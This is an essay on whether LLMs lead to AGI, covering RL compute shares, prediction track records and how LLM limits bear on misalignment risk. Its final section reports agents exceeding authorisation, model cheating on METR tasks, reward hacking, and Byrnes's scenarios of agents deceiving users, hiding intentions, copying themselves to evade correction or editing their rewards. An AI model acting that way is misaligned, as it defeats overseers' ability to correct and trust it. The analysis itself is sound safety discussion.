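These figures aren't strictly comparable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million graphics processor (GPU) hours as post-training, but that excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives a figure of about $6\times10^{23}$ operations for R1, which would be nearly a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

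Cursor, which makes the Composer models, is in an unusual position. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company applied 20 times as much RL as before to the same pretrained network. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. The 85% may also include some further pretraining on code. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, so it evidently still sees value in pretraining.

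The Allen Institute for AI's figures for Olmo are the most detailed. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 1.12 million GPU-hours for training the base model and about 97,000 more for the final stages of the reasoning model. Those final stages used 17 times as much energy as the same stages for the ordinary assistant version. Most of that energy was used to generate the model's own attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

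Final training runs also take up a small part of companies' research computing budgets, an estimated 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Experiments take up much of the rest, and RL seems to need more of them than pretraining does, relative to the length of the final run. Based on Morrison and colleagues' figures, there were 10 to 13 hours of experiments and failed runs for each hour of a final RL run, compared with about two for each hour of final pretraining. RL's share of Olmo's whole development was therefore probably well above 8%.

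RL won't necessarily keep taking a larger share of training computation. Once a company uses as much computation for RL as for pretraining, tripling the RL doubles the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure for Astra.

Studies of small models also suggest that RL has limits. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the training budget for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. In larger models, extra RL hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, and extra pretraining could raise it more. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share. In its simplified model, the best share for RL rises with the budget and then falls.

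Companies publish less about the computation their models use when answering, but DeepSeek's design choices suggest that long reasoning has become expensive. It redesigned its network so that, with a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the previous model did and a tenth of the memory for earlier tokens. Ord worries that users have to pay for such reasoning every time, whereas a company pays for training once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of a given level of ability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last.

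### Which versions of the off-ramp claim survive?

Claim (a), that scaling up text pretraining is not enough, still stands. Nobody has fully tested it, and a network with 100 times GPT-4.5's pretraining might prove it wrong. But no leading developer now relies on pretraining alone, and the claim wasn't very controversial even in 2023. Willison (2023) quotes Jeremy Howard as saying in December of that year that nearly everybody, including Altman and LeCun, agreed that the LLMs of the time would not reach AGI.

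Claim (b), that LLMs with RL, tools and images are not enough either, is still open. Astra doesn't meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, but its successors might. Some of the arguments for (b) have held up badly, especially those about planning and adapting to new puzzles. The argument from continual learning has held up better, because the shop owner's job doesn't change Astra's parameters. Claim (b) is also unclear about how much developers may add. If Astra plus continual learning turned out to be AGI, a sceptic could say that LLMs had needed something else, and OpenAI could say that it had improved an LLM.

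Claim (c) is that LLMs will have no part in the final system. Nobody can settle this before that system exists, but it looks weak because the leading general systems all have a pretrained language model at their centre. For it to be true, someone would have to build AGI without an LLM, as Sutton and Silver hope to.

Claim (d), that work on LLMs delays AGI, still can't be tested. But Chollet's complaint about resources has become less convincing, because the success of LLMs has since brought a lot of money into RL. Sutton could fairly reply that most of this money pays for short exercises with known answers, which is not what he asked for.

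### Two readings of the same facts

Sceptics can say that events went much as they expected. LeCun's 2023 thread was about models that "reactively predict the next word". OpenAI then enlarged such a model to make GPT-4.5, and a small reasoning model beat it at mathematics for a fraction of the price. The later gains came with methods that the critics had recommended, such as RL and code interpreters. Companies wouldn't have needed these methods if predicting text had been enough. In Composer 1.5, the additions took more computation than the original pretraining.

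Developers can reply that they never had to turn back, as a driver who takes the wrong exit eventually must. Nobody had to discard the language model to get from GPT-4 to Astra. DeepSeek-V4 is still a transformer that learned to predict text. Cursor improved Composer by running more RL on a network it already had, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that RL worked better when further pretraining had first reduced the network's prediction error. Most of the additions were known techniques that engineers fitted to existing models within a few years.

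Both accounts fit because one is about whether LLMs were sufficient and the other is about whether they were useful on the way. Early motorcycles were bicycles with engines, so the bicycle was a good place to start even though pedalling would never take a rider to 100 km/h. Similarly, (a) can be true while (c) is false. Other evidence is needed to separate the two camps. An equally capable system with no text pretraining would support Sutton's view, while AGI from a slightly better Astra would support OpenAI's.

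The vagueness of "LLM" also lets both sides move the boundary between the model and its tools. A sceptic can blame the LLM when a product fails and credit the tools when it succeeds. Developers do the reverse. OpenAI blamed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, then presented Astra's 99.9% as the model's achievement, although that score depended on a more helpful harness.

### A test for "still an LLM"

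It would help to settle on a definition before the next system arrives. A reasonable one is that a network is an LLM if its developers pretrained it mainly on human-written text, it produces its output one token at a time, and its parameters stay fixed during use. The last two rows of the table describe how far the whole system has moved from the chatbots of 2022 and are not part of this definition.

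| | ChatGPT (2022) | o1-preview (2024) | GPT-6 Astra in Codex (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mainly on human text | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Output one token at a time | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Parameters fixed during use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers without written reasoning | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Works without tools or saved notes | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries for Astra are partly inferences. OpenAI gives only ranges for its training data and doesn't say how much of the text other models wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes pictures and audio in pretraining, so the standard meaning of the term has also widened. OpenAI charges for Astra's output by the token, which fits token-by-token generation but doesn't prove it. The evidence for fixed parameters is better, because OpenAI offers a fixed version of the model so that its behaviour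 stays consistent.

By this definition, Astra's network is probably still an LLM, so its results count against the claim that no LLM could plan or adapt to a new task. However, the complete system is no longer the purely reactive predictor LeCun described in 2023. The definition also excludes the main alternatives. Meta's robot planner learned from video and predicts representations instead of tokens, and Sutton's agent would start without human text and keep changing its parameters.

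The share of training compute used for RL would be a poor criterion for deciding whether a system is still an LLM. By that measure, Composer 1.5 would have stopped being an LLM partway through training, when the compute used for RL exceeded the compute used for pretraining, though nothing about how it works would have changed.

Fixed parameters may be the first of the three conditions that leading systems stop meeting. DeepSeek wants to explore online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data, and Hassabis considers continual learning one of the main gaps. Frequent retraining for all users, as Cursor has done, shouldn't count as breaking the condition. But an assistant whose parameters changed permanently as it learned one user's job would no longer be an LLM on this definition, even if it had begun as one. If AGI became possible only with that change, (b) would have been right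 and (c) wrong.

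## How accurate have sceptics and optimists been since 2022?

If the leading systems are still LLMs, their results can settle some of the predictions about LLMs. Optimists have mostly gone wrong by expecting things too soon. Sceptics have done well when they predicted that something wouldn't happen within a year, and badly when they said LLMs couldn't do it at all.

### How to score a prediction

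A prediction is worth scoring if it gives a date and an outcome and was recorded before the event. Many don't define the outcome clearly enough. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is a sceptic's reply to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during that year. It predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. The date is clear, but people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully". A claim that LLMs will never do something has no date, but a single counterexample would refute it.

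The choice of predictions can also determine whether sceptics or optimists look more accurate. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) found that most of the forecasts about 2025 that she scored had overestimated AI. But she warns that people who make notable short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect a lot. Sceptics have an advantage in short-term forecasts because most dramatic things don't happen in any given year.

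One remedy is to compare the probabilities that two people gave to what actually happened. If they gave it $p_A$ and $p_B$, the first gains

$$\log_2\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

bits of credit over the second. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving each year and an optimist gives it 5%. The sceptic gains about 0.06 bits for every year without AGI, but loses 2.3 bits if it arrives, which is as much as 39 years of being right would earn. A long list of correct predictions that AGI won't come this year is therefore worth very little.

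The table has the best-known predictions from both sides and a few lesser-known ones, including one from Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who expected models to work alone for a full day by mid-2026.

| Speaker | Made | Claim | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
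| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | Wrong (74.5%) |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Leading developer's revenue at $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Right (about $20 billion) |
| Schrittwieser | 2025 | Models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Right, at 50% success |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI matches Nobel winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |
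| Amodei | January 2026 | AI can do most or all of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 | Open |
| LeCun | January 2022 | No text-trained model learns that objects move with a table | Never | Wrong by 2023 |
| Taylor | 2023 | Some easy word puzzle of a given type still defeats AI | 2025 | Wrong |
| Chollet | June 2024 | LLMs probably stay below 80% on ARC-AGI-1 | June 2025 | Mixed |
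| Marcus | December 2024 | AI can't do eight of the ten Brundage tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus | January 2025 | No system does more than four of them | End of 2025 | Right |
| LeCun | January 2025 | World models gain some common sense and displace LLMs | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Sutton | 2025 | LLMs lose their place at the leading edge | 2035 | Open |

Of the predictions that have come due, the optimists got two right out of six, and the sceptics got one right out of four, with one mixed. These totals mean almost nothing because they depend so heavily on which predictions the table includes. Without Musk's predictions, the optimists would have two out of four. If the table included all of Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025, the sceptics would have about 16 out of 20 by his own count.

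### Amodei on programming

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it, a forecast too hedged to score.

Six months after Anthropic's CEO forecast that AI would write 90% of code, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that this hadn't happened across the industry. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) found the forecast false even on the more generous reading that he meant only Anthropic. It estimated that, seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about half the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code, and 90% on a minority of teams. Including scripts run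 once and thrown away would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would understand the forecast that way.

Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research worried more about this reluctance to admit a miss than about the miss itself, and expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. If that is right, the company came close to Amodei's figure eight months after his deadline.

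The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster people work, because AI makes it easy to produce code of low value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code.

In Kahn's paraphrase, Amodei forecast in January 2026 that AI would replace all software developers' work within a year. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) quotes a weaker claim, that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. That claim would hold if models could do most of engineers' tasks, even if companies kept the engineers.

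A simple model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gives a rough check. It forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI. The model starts from the uplift $U_0$, the factor by which AI speeds up programming today, and assumes that $U-1$ doubles every $D$ months. The time until uplift reaches $U^*$ is then

$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}.$$

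Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts $U^*$ at 20. He estimates a twofold uplift in summer 2026 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is just over nine months, until January 2027, when Amodei's forecast falls due.

Anthropic is on schedule by its employees' estimates, but more than a year behind by an outsider's. The employees probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, since a METR study found that it sped developers up by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

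Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted how well it would do at coding. That describes his record fairly, but a margin of a year or two is longer than the period either of his programming forecasts covered.

### Musk's moving date

The Independent reported in July 2020 that Musk expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). The first of these dates was earlier than his previous date for full AGI, which was 2029 (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year, or the next year "for sure". In January 2026 he predicted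 AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He had also moved his date for AI smarter than all humans combined to 2030 or 2031 (NDTV, *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end*, 2026).

Musk's short-term forecasts have a poor record, and he sells his own language model. His 2020 forecast looks better when compared with what others were saying. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* says the typical expert forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. If AGI arrives in 2033, Musk's 2020 forecast will have been about eight years too early and the typical expert's about 27 years too late.

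### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to grade than most forecasts because it contains many numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted.

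Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their original graph, which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, such as the prediction that few people would use personal-assistant agents. The estimated speed-up of AI research was well below the prediction, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated it at the start.

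In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the second grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. The project also admits that it was clearly wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026. It grades its own predictions, but it publishes the spreadsheets, so critics can redo the calculations.

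The scenario's dates were also earlier than some of its authors expected. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The group moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

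Kokotajlo had done well before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 forecast of the next five years was nearly all correct. It put American limits on chip exports to China about a year and a half too late, and the wave of AI propaganda it predicted didn't come. (The newsletter's author helped to write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

### How fast have LLMs improved?

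Individual predictions can miss through bad luck, so it helps to look at measures that nobody chose in order to win an argument.

| Measure | Early value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
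| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 37.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) |

The first row amounts to at least eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once RL takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. Even people who follow the subject closely have guessed too low. One forecaster published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March his time-horizon forecast already looked clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

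METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even this larger set is nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

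The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can still measure progress after models max out any single test. But a point on the scale has no obvious meaning. The AI Futures Project interprets points in terms of revenue, which has grown tenfold at the leading company for every 15 points. The index rises by about 15 points a year, though not steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model, which may have made claims that progress had hit a wall more persuasive at the time.

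According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch AI declared its FrontierMath Tier 4 set of very hard mathematics problems saturated in September 2026, 14 months after launch. The two scores in the table aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43 in the meantime.

Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that almost 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, so a perfect score would be suspicious. The 37.2% score that Taylor reports is almost a year old, and current models have very likely done better.

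### What groups of forecasters expected

Groups have forecast benchmarks more accurately than most of the individuals in the first table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the easier tiers of FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

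These people were optimists about speed, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet their biggest error was underestimating the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the actual share.

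The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Under the report's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

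The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These results don't prove that a forecast of 2050 is too late, because an expert may think benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

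Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their date for AGI later while benchmark scores were rising. In December 2024 they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By February 2026 the date was 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, so the expected wait had grown from about six years to seven. By July the date had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. Forecasters who had already expected fast progress on benchmarks had no reason to bring their dates forward when it happened.

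### Three kinds of sceptical claim

The sceptics' best-known failed predictions concern things that LLMs couldn't do at the time. Sceptics were right that GPT-4 was bad at planning and that GPT-4o was bad at Chollet's puzzles, but wrong to treat these limitations as permanent.

In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and found that they still struggle to. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between performance on tidy tests and on messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

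The claim that LLMs will never become AGI differs from both because no benchmark can settle it. A model may pass a test and still lack something the test left out, or fail now and pass next year.

Whether the failures of the first kind should make us doubt this larger claim depends on the reason behind it. Suppose someone was 70% sure of a theory that producing text one token at a time rules out both planning and AGI. They thought models had a 10% chance of mastering planning tests within three years if the theory was true, and a 50% chance otherwise. When models do master the tests, confidence in the theory should fall to

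$$\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.5}\approx 32\%.$$

If the theory is instead that AGI requires a system whose parameters keep changing as it works, it implies little about planning tests. The chance of the observed results might then be 40% if the theory is true and 50% if it is false, which would lower confidence only from 70% to 65%. LeCun made the first kind of argument, so the planning results should lower his confidence considerably. Sutton and Hassabis rely more on the second, which those results barely weaken.

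Optimists often argue that the remaining failures will be temporary because every failure so far has been. But developers tend to first fix the problems they can test and reward automatically, so the remaining ones may be harder. Still, sceptics aren't learning from the evidence if they replace each refuted example with a new one and stay just as confident.

The same reasoning applies to optimists. Musk's missed dates are a good reason to distrust his next one, but they provide almost no evidence about whether LLMs will lead to AGI by 2040. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in forecasting 2025 benchmark results, so one year of accurate forecasts does little to show which group is right about AGI.

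## Would the insufficiency of language models lower or raise misalignment risk?

If LLMs don't lead to AGI, it isn't obvious that misalignment risk would be lower. LeCun and Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make future brain-like AI safe, both think LLMs won't get there, but they disagree about the danger. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Byrnes expects that whatever replaces LLMs will be willing to kill everyone unless somebody first invents a way to prevent it.

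Misalignment risk here means the chance that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, with catastrophic and irreversible results. It doesn't include people using an obedient system to do harm. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on the clearest cases, such as an AI that behaves well while it waits for a good opportunity to murder its programmers.

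### A simple model of the risk

Let $s$ be the probability that LLMs, with whatever RL and tools developers add, lead to AGI. Let $r_1$ be the risk of catastrophe if they do, and $r_2$ the risk if a successor gets there instead. The total risk is

$$R = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2.$$

Someone who becomes more doubtful about LLMs lowers $s$. If $s$ falls by $\Delta$, the total changes by $\Delta\,(r_2 - r_1)$, so the total falls only if the successor is safer than an LLM would have been. If the successor might never arrive, $r_2$ has to be multiplied by the chance that it does.

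The table shows this with invented numbers. The risk from LLM-based AGI is always 10%, and a reader of LeCun's arguments lowers $s$ from 70% to 30%.

| Invented case | Chance that a successor arrives | Risk if it does | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Safer | 100% | 5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| More dangerous | 100% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| More dangerous at first, but people use the delay to make it safer | 100% | 8% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
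| More dangerous, but may never arrive | 30% | 20% | 8.8% | 7.2% |

A delay doesn't reduce the total by itself. Ten extra years lower $r_2$ only if somebody uses them to make the successor safer. (They are worth a lot to the people who live through them, but the model counts only whether the catastrophe happens.)

The gap between $r_1$ and $r_2$ depends on how much the successor differs from an LLM. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm won't reach AGI as it stands. The report divides the possible remedies into "evolutions" and paradigm shifts. Continual learning, longer memory and better training for agents are evolutions, because many researchers already work on them with leading models. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely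 new architecture or training procedure. The report's examples include pretraining by RL, which is roughly what Sutton wants, and explicit world models, which LeCun wants.

If Hassabis is right and evolutions are enough, $r_2$ is probably close to $r_1$. A paradigm shift could make the two very different, but Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Any figure for $r_2$ is then a guess about a system nobody has designed yet.

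### Would anyone use the extra time?

The simplest reason to think a stall in LLMs would lower the risk is that it would give people longer to study AI and pass laws about it. Byrnes accepts this much in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he says he would rather AGI came later, other things being equal, and guesses it is 5 to 25 years away. LeCun is already building a successor to LLMs, but he said in June that it's "not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

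The stall might also shorten the wait for a successor, since Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may look harder for new algorithms if scaling reaches a limit. Hardware would keep improving meanwhile. By their figures, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, or 58 times as much after a decade. Spending on hardware has also grown about 2.5 times a year, though it would presumably slow down if LLMs disappointed investors. A new algorithm arriving after ten years would therefore have far more computing power available, and its developers could go more quickly from a first demonstration to running millions of copies.

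Most safety researchers would also have to change what they study. Byrnes estimates that over 90% of those working on AGI alignment study LLMs, and he calls his own work on other designs "a bit of a lonely pursuit". If LLMs do not lead to AGI, ten more years of research on them may do little to reduce $r_2$.

He thinks campaigns to slow AI down have a similar problem, because they mostly attack LLMs. A researcher who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can say "I don't like LLMs either!" and be mistaken for an ally. LeCun is at most that kind of ally, since he opposes slowing down AI development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

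### Are LLMs too limited to be dangerous?

LeCun's main argument for calm is that LLMs can't become capable enough to threaten humanity. In a Paris lecture reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he answered Amodei's call to slow down by saying LLMs are "very limited". In Seoul in October, he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

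The exception for software matters because a system needs software skills to break into other computers. LLMs have caused this kind of harm without being AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that year in which agents exceeded what their developers had authorised.

LeCun's "zero concerns" referred to these incidents, although Fortune's headline applies the phrase to human extinction. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" in "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the incidents. But his description of the agents isn't very reassuring, because alignment researchers have long worried about systems that do what they have been asked in a way nobody wanted.

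A limit on what LLMs can do also wouldn't stop their abilities from spreading. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They list recent achievements that might become this cheap, including an AI system that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. Both attackers and defenders would benefit. The simple model leaves out any harm such systems do before their successor arrives, though LeCun may still be right that they couldn't take over the world.

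The argument also holds only until a successor to LLMs arrives. LeCun hopes that AMI's systems will anticipate, plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If they do, he will need a reason other than the limits of LLMs to think that they are safe.

### Safety constraints inside a planner

He argues that developers can put safety constraints in the hard-wired part of his planner's cost function, so that the system rejects any plan that breaks them. Developers can also train an LLM to refuse dangerous requests, as he pointed out in Seoul, but refusal is a learned behavior that a clever prompt may get around. Engineers could read a hard-wired constraint and test it separately from the rest of the system.

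That would be an advantage, but the constraint applies to what the system predicts, and the prediction can be wrong. Suppose a kitchen robot must never move a knife within half a metre of a person. If its vision network doesn't recognise a child under a blanket, its planner won't penalise a plan that swings the knife past the child.

Better planning can make this problem worse. Meta's robot arm considered about 8,000 candidate plans before each move. If one candidate in 10,000 were harmful but passed the safety check (an invented rate), the chance of finding at least one among 8,000 would be

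$$1 - 0.9999^{8000} \approx 55\%.$$

With only ten candidates, it would be 0.1%. The planner would choose the harmful plan only if that plan also did well at the task, but breaking a rule often makes a task easier. So a planner that searches more widely needs more accurate constraints. Many constraints are also hard to write down. Not manipulating people, for example, is harder to specify than keeping a knife away from them.

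LeCun expects engineers to deal with such problems as they come up. He said in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft became very safe through the study of crashes. This worked because each crash did limited damage and the investigators survived. Byrnes doubts that either would be true if a very capable AI failed.

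### Can users correct a badly chosen reward?

Sutton's proposed agent learns from rewards, so its safety depends on what those rewards are. The agent would be rewarded for a mix of measurements, and the user's satisfaction would adjust that mix. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver and Sutton argue that this feedback would help to "identify and correct any misalignment".

In a podcast, Silver applied this to an old thought experiment about a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world with them. If the machine's overall goal were human well-being, he said, it would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising long before then. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained to be done.

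Byrnes replies that the agent could get a high reward without giving anyone what they wanted. If it earns reward for the steps on a user's fitness tracker, it can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from turning the agent off. Adding the user's ratings to the reward gives it a reason to bully or deceive the user into rating it highly. Even if the system can combine 100 measurements in any proportion, Byrnes argues, a clever method of choosing among the combinations doesn't help when every one has some loophole of this kind.

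Byrnes agrees that any competent developer would notice the paint shaker and change the reward, and he thinks this cycle of testing and repair will keep working for a good while. Programmers used it when an AI in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. But Byrnes expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair, because an agent that wants to keep its goal will then hide its intentions or copy itself somewhere else.

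One reader objected that developers might have to solve this problem anyway to build very capable agents, since nobody wants to buy a product that cheats. Byrnes answered that developers will train away flagrant lying and cheating by ordinary means, but he worries about the deception they don't notice. An agent that tries to deceive people and fails would be a useful warning, but training against those failures might only produce an agent that deceives better.

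Even a perfect reward might not produce the right goals. The agent plans with its value function, an estimate learned from past situations that can be wrong in new ones. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's effects, in effect editing their own reward. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer may not want an agent to edit the reward he gave it. The agent's next reward would normally correct a mistaken estimate, but by then the agent may already have done something irreversible.

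Developers could reduce the danger by rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might work, but it would give up long-term planning, a main attraction of Sutton's approach. Some companies might accept a safer, less ambitious agent, but their competitors might not.

Byrnes believes that a good reward function probably exists, because human brains somehow make most people care about one another, but he says nobody has found it yet. He bases his forecast of ruthless behaviour "by default" on reasoning about algorithms and on analogies with people, since no agent of the kind he fears exists to experiment on. The weaker claim, that Silver and Sutton haven't shown how to prevent such behaviour, seems hard to dispute.

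### What might disappear along with human text

Byrnes is much less worried about LLMs, at least the early ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he explains that pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour, so a network trained on people's polite writing in some situation writes politely there too. An RL agent that sees a man queueing for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream, and doesn't pick up a wish to queue or a feeling that pushing in is wrong.

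He uses made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation. A network with random parameters might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining, the imitation stage, raises this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and RL with automatic checks to 30%. Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages about 8 times, so imitation accounts for 95% of the improvement, measured in doublings. If LLMs also pick up human habits of cooperation through imitation, a successor that never imitates people would start without those habits.

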